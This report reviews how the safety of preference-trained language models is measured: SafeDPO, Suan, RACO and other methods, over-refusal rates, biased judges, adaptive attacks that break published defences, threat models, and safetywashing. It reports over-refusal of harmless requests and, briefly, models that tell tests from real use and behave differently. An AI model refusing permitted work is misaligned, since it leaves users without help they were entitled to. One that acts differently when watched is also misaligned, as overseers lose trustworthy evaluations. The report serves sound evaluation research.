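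GPT-4 ranked helpfulness the other way round, giving the fine-tuned model an average of 4.3 out of 10 and SafeDPO 8.1. The human raters had instructions to ignore safety when they judged helpfulness, whereas GPT-4 tended to treat harmful answers as unhelpful. When a user asked for the best scams, for example, GPT-4 gave a detailed list 1 for helpfulness and gave 8 to a response that recommended freelancing and dividend-paying stocks. Asking a judge about safety and helpfulness separately therefore doesn't guarantee separate measurements. Kim and colleagues sensibly got around this by comparing helpfulness only on prompts where both models had answered safely. On those prompts, GPT-5.1 preferred SafeDPO's response to Safe RLHF's 60% of the time.

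### The price in refusals

The over-refusal that SafeDPO showed on one model appeared much more widely in September 2026. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters from the Mistral, Falcon, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek and OLMo families. They first trained each model to follow general instructions, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO, the variant with a squared error), with SafeDPO, and with their own method, Suan.

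The loss for Suan has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + \tau\big) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\rho(y)\big)$$

The first term favours the winning response. Because $\tau$ is positive and has a plus sign, updates from pairs that the model already gets right shrink sooner during training. The margin in SafeDPO has a minus sign, so these updates shrink later. The second term is zero when a response is as probable as it was in the reference model, and it grows if the probability moves in either direction. It is meant to prevent the winning response from becoming less likely during training, a known weakness of DPO.

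Cherednichenko and Klypa measured how often models gave harmful answers, using 100 to 540 requests from each of four fixed prompt sets: MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and SORRY-Bench. They call this the attack success rate, although they sent the requests without an attack. They measured over-refusal with 100 of XSTest's harmless prompts and 1,320 difficult ones from OR-Bench, a larger test of the same kind. A language-model judge also graded the quality of answers to ordinary questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives averages over the eight models, and the harmful-response rate is also averaged over the four prompt sets.

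| Training | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Quality on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 3.7 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.6 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.0 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 3.9 |

DPO and SafeDPO nearly eliminated harmful answers, but Cherednichenko and Klypa call the resulting over-refusal catastrophic. The Mistral model trained with DPO refused 45% of the OR-Bench prompts. When asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, it replied that this was illegal. SafeDPO's answers also became much worse, and a model that writes badly enough may look safe only because its answers are useless.

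Suan refused fewer harmless prompts than DPO or SafeDPO with every model on both tests. However, it answered harmful requests more often than SafeDPO in all 32 combinations of model and prompt set, and more often than DPO in 31 of them. The abstract's claim of "superior safety alignment" is accurate only if the phrase means a combination of harmlessness, helpfulness and willingness to answer, as it does in the paper. It would be false if the phrase meant harmlessness alone. Readers can see this because the paper reports the scores separately.

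Separate scores also let readers weigh the two kinds of mistake themselves. Compared with SafeDPO, Suan gives about eight more harmful answers per hundred harmful requests, and 10 to 17 fewer refusals per hundred harmless requests that look suspicious. A developer of a homework assistant might accept that tradeoff, while one whose users often ask about chemistry or drugs might not. The choice depends on how often users make each kind of request and how bad each mistake would be, which the table doesn't show.

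There are reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. Cherednichenko and Klypa name the judge that graded quality but not the one that decided whether an answer was harmful, and they chose Suan's settings partly from results on these same tests. Their DPO baseline also differs from the one that looked very unsafe in the SafeDPO experiments, because they built its training pairs from the safety labels. It is closer to the version that Kim and colleagues trained on harmlessness labels, but that version refused only 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 37% for this baseline. The two papers used different models, training settings and judges, so severe over-refusal may depend on how developers apply DPO as much as on the loss itself.

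### Other ways to score harmlessness

A paper can report harmlessness separately without giving the number of harmful answers. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on two DPO losses at once, one built from helpfulness comparisons and the other from harmlessness comparisons. A change to the model that reduces one loss often increases the other. The paper's method, RACO, takes a weighted sum of the changes that would reduce each loss, then adds a correction to help the objective that benefits less from that sum. It also caps the correction so that an objective the user gave little weight cannot dominate.

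Chen and colleagues score helpfulness and harmlessness with two separate judge models from BeaverTails, a safety benchmark whose preference labels come from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. They plot the two scores against each other for five weightings, which shows the trade-off far better than a single number could. But readers can't tell from a higher harmlessness score whether 2% or 20% of the answers are harmful. The researchers also report win rates from GPT-5.1, which they instructed to put harmlessness first. With equal weights, RACO's win rates in eight comparisons with other methods ranged from 47% to 71%.

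An example from Chen and colleagues shows why a harmlessness score should be reported with an over-refusal rate. A user asks for slang terms for adult films. Models trained with two rival methods supply lists with many warnings, while the RACO model declines and discusses how film critics analyse the genre. Chen and colleagues count the RACO response as safer, and it probably is, but many people would consider the question harmless and the response an over-refusal.

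*Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports separate win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its method, GRAO, samples eight responses to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely, while also imitating a reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, compares the trained model's responses with the human-preferred ones in the HH dataset. It judges helpfulness on the helpful part of the data and harmlessness on the harmless part. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, GRAO scored 68.0% on harmlessness and 64.6% on helpfulness, compared with 61.9% and 57.8% for DPO.

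Splitting the score this way shows that improving one quality did not worsen the other. The harmlessness figure is still a preference claim, though. A response wins if the judge finds it less harmful than the dataset's answer, which was itself only the better of two. It is also unclear whether ties count, because Wang and colleagues' formula includes only wins, while their appendix describes the results as wins and ties combined. This could matter a great deal on harmful requests, where two polite refusals would often tie. Finally, DeepSeek-V3, the judge, also supplied the reward during GRAO's training. GRAO was therefore optimized for the judge's verdicts, whereas DPO learned from human annotators' choices.

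*Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2025) reports an absolute safety rate for Falcon 11B, an open model. The researchers filtered the PKU-SafeRLHF data into pairs of safer and less safe responses and trained the model on them with a range of preference losses. Their safety score is the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's safety classifier, does not assign to any of six categories of harm, such as hate speech and criminal planning. The average score on an ordinary and an adversarial version of ALERT, a large prompt set, rose from 57.64% to 99.90%.

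The result supports the case for safety labels. The losses were mostly standard ones with no term for harm, so the models must have learned about safety from the way the researchers built the pairs. But a score of 99.90% means only that one classifier flagged one response in a thousand as unsafe. The training also damaged the model's general abilities, particularly in mathematics. Alami and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and recommend the loss they found best balanced safety and performance. Their conclusion that such training can be enough to build "safe and robust models" is too strong, because a single classifier's scores on a fixed set of prompts can't establish that.

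### Tests and scorers from the training source

Much of this evidence comes from one family of data. SafeDPO's main test prompts are new to the model, but they come from the same dataset as its training prompts and were collected and labelled in the same way. The test therefore measures how well the model handles more requests of a familiar kind. Kim and colleagues accept that the dataset may not reflect the variety of real situations.

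Their XSTest results suggest that measured safety depends on the source of the prompts. GPT-4 judged 96.6% of Safe RLHF's responses to prompts from the training source to be safe, but GPT-5.1 judged only 84.5% of its responses to XSTest's harmful prompts to be safe. SACPO fell from 96.1% to 86.0%. The change of judge or a different mix of requests may explain some of the drop. SafeDPO stayed at 100% on XSTest, but with the extra refusals.

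The scorer can also come from the same source as the training signal. Kim and colleagues rescored their models with an older reward model and cost model, which closely resemble the ones that Safe RLHF uses in training. On a scale from 0 to 10, Safe RLHF got 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3, whereas the newer scorers used for the main results gave them 4.2 and 4.6. Safe RLHF also led on average harmlessness by 11.8 to 7.7 with the older cost model, but trailed by 3.6 to 6.0 with the newer one. Safe RLHF had learned to produce responses that its own scorers rate highly, so an evaluation that used only those scorers would have ranked it clearly ahead.

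The newer models, which Kim and colleagues treat as independent, are independent of Safe RLHF's training. But the group that published them also published the dataset, so the models probably reflect similar ideas about what counts as harm. SafeDPO learned from that dataset's safety labels. If the annotators had regularly labeled advice on reading a partner's messages as safe, those labels would not have taught SafeDPO to avoid giving such advice, or taught a cost model to penalize it.

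## The case for tests the method was not built to pass

Because a scorer can share the mistakes of the training data, some researchers accept a safety claim only after the method passes tests that its designers did not prepare for. New benchmarks and open-ended audits can serve as such tests, but these researchers care most about attacks.

The argument for testing with attacks is that people who intend harm may not stop at a refusal. A fraudster who asks for a phishing email and is refused can reword the request and try again. Underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that let less skilled people carry out attacks, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A harmful-response rate on plain requests measures how a model responds to people who ask once and give up. That covers many users, such as a teenager who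 wants to get into a classmate's account and loses interest after one refusal, but not a fraudster who keeps rewording the request.

An average is also weak evidence about the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. But attackers don't choose inputs at random, and once they find a failure they can reuse it.

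For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues measure robustness by taking the worst allowed version of each input and then averaging over the inputs. Applied to harmful requests, the difference is

$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x)\big], \qquad \text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} h(x')\Big]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the probability that the model answers the request $x$ harmfully, and $A(x)$ is the set of all versions of that request that the attacker could send. A few hundred requests give a rough estimate of the average case, but nobody can try every version in $A(x)$ to find the worst case. An attack that succeeds on 5% of requests shows that the worst-case rate is at least about 5%, but it could be far higher.

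Researchers are also poorly placed to find the faults in their own methods. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence easily come to believe in it, and they ask authors to then try as hard as they can to break it. Faults are even harder to find when the test data resembles the training data. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) show that a model trained to resist attacks on one dataset looks more robust when the test prompts come from the same dataset or a similar one. SafeDPO's main test and the tests of Suan have similar weaknesses.

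### How defences for image classifiers failed

Research on image classifiers provides the main precedent. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry, and researchers have proposed many defences against such changes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from one leading conference, all of which were supposed to work even against attackers with full access to the model. Six defences failed completely and one failed in part under the conditions the original authors had set. One of the two that held up involved training the model on attacked images, and its authors had already run the checks for misleading results that Athalye and colleagues list. The model still labelled only 47% of attacked images correctly.

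Almost no papers on new defences reported adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Twelve of the 13 teams accepted the result, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and they call the problem "methodological rather than technical". A common mistake was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

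Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. They did report on every defence they picked. They also accept that some of the techniques may improve robustness, and say only that the papers had not shown it. If authors who attacked their own defences still overestimated them, a method paper with no attacks gives very little reason to believe a claim of robustness.

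### Why research on language models may repeat the pattern

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) count more than 50 published defences that researchers had broken in earlier work. They blame the lack of progress in that work on a narrow focus on better benchmark numbers, and they fear that work on language models will also make little progress.

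They also think that language models are harder to test than image classifiers, because an image label is either right or wrong, while people disagree about what is harmful. Benchmarks also often blend several kinds of harm into one score. Some count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, for example, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A poor score may then reflect a developer's policy rather than a weakness under attack.

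Weak attacks also make test results hard to interpret. A standard attack on an undefended image classifier nearly always succeeded, so a low success rate was evidence that a defence worked. When Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025, automated attacks on language models often failed even without a defence, and skilled people did better. A low success rate could therefore mean that the model was robust or that the attack was poor.

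In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 language-model defences with adaptive attacks and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Schwinn and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic in expecting that the computation and effort needed to attack large models would keep most outsiders from re-testing published defences. But the 2025 team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the computation and effort may still deter smaller groups.

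Schwinn and colleagues want more papers to take on small problems that researchers can measure properly. The group suggests testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. It also suggests training a model to keep a key secret unless it receives one particular input. Testers then know that a successful attack exists, so if theirs fails, it was too weak. Finally, the group asks academics to work mainly on open models, which don't change without notice, and to compare results on shared leaderboards.

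Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tests may drift from real threats. Some image defences that resisted small pixel changes failed against simple colour changes. Real attackers also face whole systems, with filters and monitoring around the model, and new models may soon make a narrow result obsolete. These are good reasons to treat simple tests as an addition to realistic ones, as Schwinn and colleagues do. If a method paper showed that its model never used slurs under strong attack, readers would learn that the training can withstand such attacks, but not whether the model would give advice on weapons.

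### What an adversarial test must specify

Security researchers call the description of an attacker and the attacker's limits a threat model. Carlini and colleagues consider it part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. This invented example shows what a method paper could state:

| What to state | Example |
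|---|---|
| The attacker and the goal | A customer of a chat service who wants instructions for fraud |
| Access | The attacker can send messages and read replies, but can't see or change the model's parameters |
| Effort | Up to 50 attempts per request |
| Adaptation | The attacker knows the training method and changes each attempt in light of earlier replies |
| Success | At least one reply contains instructions that a fraud investigator considers usable |

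Carlini and colleagues argue that tests should assume an attacker who knows the method. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Developers can keep a small secret, such as a password, if they can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by using the system. A published training method doesn't meet these conditions. If the developers also release the trained model, attackers have full access to it.

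Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's effort. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, they do not consider the first defence more robust. But testers have to stop somewhere, so a paper should at least report where they stopped.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of how much the number of attempts matters. In the original study, Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 31% of 160 plain requests with one try per request. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each request 50 times, at a setting that made the answers more random, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of them. Their judge was not identical to the one in the original study, but they expected the two to agree in most cases.

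Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if someone builds it after the defence is complete, knowing how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. If the defence then changes, researchers need a new attack. They compare this final attack to test data in machine learning, which researchers should save for the end.

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the definition of success from the judge that applies it. Authors need to write down which answers count as harmful before anyone can say how often the judge is wrong. They also need to check the judge under attack, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language-model judges do not measure robustness reliably.

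### Why a list of plain requests is not an attack

The "attack success rate" that Cherednichenko and Klypa report comes from fixed lists of plain requests, so it represents only an attacker who asks directly and doesn't adapt to the model. Sending every model the same list makes comparison easy, but it means nobody looks for the weak points of any particular model. A list of old jailbreaks has the same limitation, because their inventors adapted them to other models.

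Such a list is still useful for finding bad models. If a model readily explains how to commit fraud when asked directly, an attacker doesn't need a clever prompt. A good result is less informative, and Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptation as necessary but "of very limited utility".

The requests may also be a poor guide to real misuse. Beyer and colleagues point out that the common lists consist mostly of short, repetitive questions in English, with no surrounding conversation. Some requests aren't harmful. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-tested include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others concern political activities, and they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A new training method could lower the score on such a list by teaching a model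 to refuse questions about dating apps.

### From a model's score to a deployed system

Even a model that withstood strong attacks might not be safe to deploy. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that no test of a model by itself can settle the matter. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

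$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is what developers build around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and $C$ is the setting, including the users, the task and the human oversight. Suppose that two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system is probably safer, but any test of the model alone gives both clinics the same score.

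The model itself can also change after the test. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a small Llama model to be fragile. It scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three fixed sets of harmful requests, where higher is safer. After one step of further training on harmless data, the scores fell to 0.54, 0.09 and 0.43. Ordinary models may be much less fragile, but the original scores did not reveal this model's fragility. According to the AAP press release, some models can now also tell a test from real use and behave differently.

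To find out what current benchmarks measure, Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 of them. Their eight dimensions concern how a system works with its users:

- clarifying vague requests
- letting users steer how the model reaches an answer
- helping users check the answer
- remembering earlier turns
- maintaining a shared understanding
- sharing the work of correcting misunderstandings
- adapting to the individual user
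- reflecting realistic workflows and oversight

Two trained coders from outside the team independently scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on every dimension, where 2 means the benchmark explicitly measures that dimension. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87.

All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for helping users check answers, and 15 scored 0 for letting users steer the process. The exception, with a score of 1, was τ-bench, which tests models that use tools on behalf of customers. The SimPO paper relied on three of the audited benchmarks. Out of a possible 16 points, TruthfulQA got 0, Arena-Hard got 1 and MT-Bench got 4.

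Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether the surroundings matter in practice, using three models and four sets of instructions. When the instructions told Claude Opus 4.7 to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer, its average score for helping users check answers rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. The study is small, with only 12 vague prompts per condition, but the effect on Claude is large.

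The same result undermines their rule that a score at one level gives an upper bound for claims at higher levels, which would mean a deployed system could be no better than its model's score. The right instructions raised Claude's score far above what it achieved without them, and filters can also make a system safer than the model inside it. A model's score therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the safety of a deployment.

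Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to readers who value model tests because they are cheap and comparable. They argue that comparability is no substitute for measuring the right thing, and that laboratories could compare systems by agreeing on fixed instructions and tools. Some companies already monitor their deployed products, but clicks and retention show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check its answers. In response to the concern that eleven benchmarks were too small a sample, Vishwarupe and colleagues added five more and found the same pattern.

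The most serious objection to the audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues is that its dimensions come from research on how people use computers, so a list drawn from AI safety would have produced a different audit. They concede this and say the two audits would complement each other. The choice of dimensions matters a good deal for safety claims, because none of them covers resistance to attack and most of the benchmarks test helpfulness or general ability. The audit shows that popular benchmarks leave out much of what happens between a system and its users, but it doesn't show how well dedicated attack tests predict harm in deployment. The example of the two clinics supports their main argument better, and it doesn't depend on the choice of dimensions.

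Researchers who propose a training method can answer that all this is irrelevant, since they make no claim about any deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues in effect accept this answer, because they hold that evidence is sufficient for a claim at its own level. Carlini and colleagues similarly hold that an attack outside the stated threat model does not refute a defence. By these standards, the DPO paper's claim that its method matches human preferences requires no attack tests or studies of deployed systems.

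This answer applies only to authors who keep to the narrower claim. Alami and colleagues go beyond it when they write of "safe and robust models", because they are claiming robustness and many readers will take the phrase as a statement about deployment. Authors can test robustness on the models they have trained. They usually can't test a deployment, because they don't know who will use the method or what those people will build around the model, so they should leave claims about deployment to the developers of the finished system.

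## Whether preferred answers are safer answers

Experiments since 2024 give little evidence that judges reliably prefer safer answers or that training on preferences reliably makes models safer, so there is little reason to use a win rate in place of a harmlessness score. Preference and safety sometimes improve together, but this depends heavily on the prompts and the training data.

### How judges weigh safety and style

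Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks in the SimPO paper, to find out what a judge's verdict depends on. They rewrote the instructions to make the judge compare two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The instructions defined each criterion but not its weight. They defined safety, for example, as answering only the safe parts of a request if a full answer would break a law or might hurt someone.

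Feuer and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare each assistant's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. Most of the assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B with different post-training. The assistants' style scores correlated perfectly with their overall scores, while safety scores were nearly identical for most assistants. One version of Llama-3-8B ranked above GPT-4, which Feuer and colleagues attributed to its long, didactic and blandly polite answers.

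They then used a panel of four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the correlation between each criterion's score and the overall score, averaged over the judges. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
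| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

A correlation doesn't measure how large the differences are, so the respectable figure for safety could come from assistants that are almost equally safe. For example, if four assistants score 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.4 for safety and 10, 20, 30 and 40 overall, the correlation is 1.

The safety scores may have been so similar because the judge gave safety little weight, or because the questions rarely raised safety issues. Arena-Hard consists largely of questions on subjects such as programming, mathematics and business. An answer about how to read a spreadsheet is unlikely to do harm, so even a judge that gave safety great weight would score most such answers as ties on safety.

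When Feuer and colleagues analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, they found that its ratings for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. A near-perfect correlation with style therefore doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts. The factors that the criteria had in common explained 87% of the variation in style ratings but only 4% of the variation in safety ratings. On these questions, GPT-4o's ratings of an answer's correctness, completeness and style are almost no help in predicting how it rated the answer's safety.

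Feuer and colleagues tested what changes a verdict by altering their top-scoring model's answers and having GPT-4o-mini judge them again. For one version, the researchers themselves made one important fact wrong in each answer. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers for the other three versions.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Plain, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
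| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that had scored 50 would score 43.5 with the factual errors and 2 with the sarcasm. In one answer about building a chatbot, the researchers changed the advice from formatting data consistently to formatting it inconsistently. The sarcastic version kept the correct advice, so a user would be better off with it.

The comparison is not quite even, because the error affected one sentence of a long answer while the sarcasm ran throughout. It also tests accuracy rather than safety. The experiment shows that this judge was lenient about mistakes, but none of the changes made an answer dangerous, so it does not show how the judge would treat instructions for a crime.

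Feuer and colleagues also compared whole benchmarks, using the scores of eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with fixed answers, correlated at 0.94, and Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, which both rely on preferences, correlated at 0.81. Correlations between a preference benchmark and a fixed-answer one were lower, ranging from 0.40 to 0.68 across the four pairs. This fits the idea that preference benchmarks measure something different from fixed-answer ones, but eight models are too few to establish it. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. LiveBench also covers subjects such as coding and mathematics, so a weak correlation with it is weak evidence about harm.

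### What preference training does to safety scores

A more direct test is to measure a model's safety before and after preference training. Feuer and colleagues did this with a safety score that combines twelve existing tests, including a collection of jailbreaks, a test of social bias and XSTest. They applied five preference methods to a version of Llama-3-8B that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Two of these methods have not come up earlier in this report: R-DPO, a variant of DPO, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

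| Preference training | Arena-Hard score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 43.1 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 48.5 |

All five methods raised the preference score on Arena-Hard, but four of them lowered the safety score. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) lowered the safety score by almost five points while more than doubling the preference score. A paper that reported only Arena-Hard would have shown ORPO as a clear improvement.

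Some of these figures are uncertain because Feuer and colleagues report different ones elsewhere in the paper. There, the starting model has an Arena-Hard score of 9.2 and the DPO model has a safety score of 48.5. That safety score would turn DPO's small loss of safety into a small gain. ORPO's safety score fell by much more than the stated margin of error of about 0.3 points.

DPO did better on two other fine-tuned models. It raised the safety score by 0.4 points and the Arena-Hard score by 8 on one model, and by 5 and 23 points on the other. So preference and safety scores can rise together, but the size of one gain doesn't reliably predict the size of the other. All these experiments used preference data from UltraFeedback, which focuses mainly on helpfulness, so large safety gains would have been surprising.

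The HH dataset should give preference training a better chance of improving safety, since part of it concerns harmlessness. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 100,000 of its pairs. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the fine-tuned model. They tested the models before this training, after fine-tuning and after preference training. The table gives the changes from the first test, averaged over all four models and both methods.

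| Area | What the test measures | Average change | Step mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of a provocative sentence | Negligible | Fine-tuning raised it slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Stereotypes | How often the model agrees with 1,152 prejudiced statements | 150% more often | Fine-tuning |
| Ethics | How often the model fails to recognize 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% less often | Fine-tuning, then PPO and DPO |
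| Truthfulness | Accuracy on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA | 25% lower | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals information it was told to keep private | 12% more often | PPO and DPO |

Only ethics improved, with the share of wrong actions that the models missed falling from 57% before training to 38% after PPO and 40% after DPO. Agreement with stereotyped statements rose from less than 40% to more than 80%.

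However, a single change in behaviour could explain both results. In the stereotype test, the model had to say whether it agreed with a prejudiced statement, so the bad answer was always "yes". In the ethics test, it had to say whether an action was wrong, and since all the actions were wrong, the right answer was always "yes". A model that had merely become more likely to say yes would look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users, but they apply this explanation only to the stereotype results. Including some harmless actions in the ethics test would have shown whether the models had learned to recognize wrongdoing.

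A basic limit of preference data is that preferred responses can still be toxic. Li and colleagues ran a toxicity detector over the training responses and found that 5.7% of the preferred ones were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses therefore teaches it some toxicity, and training it to favor them over the rejected ones then removes some of that toxicity.

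The privacy test mostly measures whether a model sticks to an earlier instruction when a later request conflicts with it. Li and colleagues gave a model details such as several people's phone numbers, told it to keep them private, and then asked for one of them. The user asking for the number had just supplied it, so failing the test is less alarming than its name suggests.

Three of the five areas got worse after training on a dataset meant partly to make models harmless. But most of the decline in truthfulness and fairness came from fine-tuning, not from PPO or DPO. None of the tests measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests. The models are also small and old. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier work found that these were not inherently more trustworthy in the same areas, but did not test this.

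Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) counted harmful answers in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started from a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and trained it with PPO, DPO, ORPO or KTO on the same data. About half of the data was general preference pairs, and the rest was pairs of safe and unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. For comparison, they also had the starting model write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one that PPO's reward model scored highest.

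The table shows the harmful-response rate on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and from two other sources, at a low sampling temperature.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 responses | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

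All four training methods reduced harmful answers, but this isn't evidence that preference training in general makes models safer. The fine-tuned model used for comparison had seen no safety data, while the other models had seen thousands of pairs with safety labels. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the design is unusual. The comparison among the four methods is fairer because they all used the same data, and it shows that a test from the training source can hide large differences between methods. ORPO and PPO differ by about one percentage point on PKU-SafeRLHF, the training source, but by fifty on DataAdvisor.

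Sampling 16 responses helped very little on DataAdvisor, probably because the fine-tuned model answered nine in ten of its requests harmfully, and a reward model can only pick a safe response if at least one of the 16 is safe.

Janiak and colleagues also measured factuality, conciseness, diversity, and proactivity (offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request). Models that scored well on these qualities were not reliably safer. KTO and DPO gave the most factual answers on prompts from new sources, but KTO answered about a third of the harmful requests there. A judge that valued factual answers would approve of both, although DPO is far safer. DPO's long answers made it good at offering alternatives but poor at being concise. PPO best balanced proactivity and conciseness.

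At the low temperature, every method refused about 2% or less of ordinary requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa reported much more over-refusal for DPO, but they tested it on harmless requests that look suspicious.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) also favours DPO for safety. It compares six training methods using four models that developers had already made safe. ORPO was the most effective at undoing the models' safety training, and DPO was the best at restoring it, but DPO also made the models less useful.

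### Whether the safer model is only the more capable one

A higher score on a safety test can also come from general ability. For example, a model that knows more facts will repeat fewer misconceptions, even if nobody has tried to make it safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting such gains in capability as progress in safety. It measures how closely scores on common safety tests follow general ability.

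They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, then combined the scores:

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. Principal component analysis sets the weights, whose squares add up to one, so that the combined scores vary as much as possible between models. The combined score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test scores. It ranged from −7.6 for a model with half a billion parameters to 4.9 for the large Mixtral 8x22B.

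Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. They reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

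| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing right and wrong | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Preferences of a language-model judge | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Preferences of visitors | 62% |
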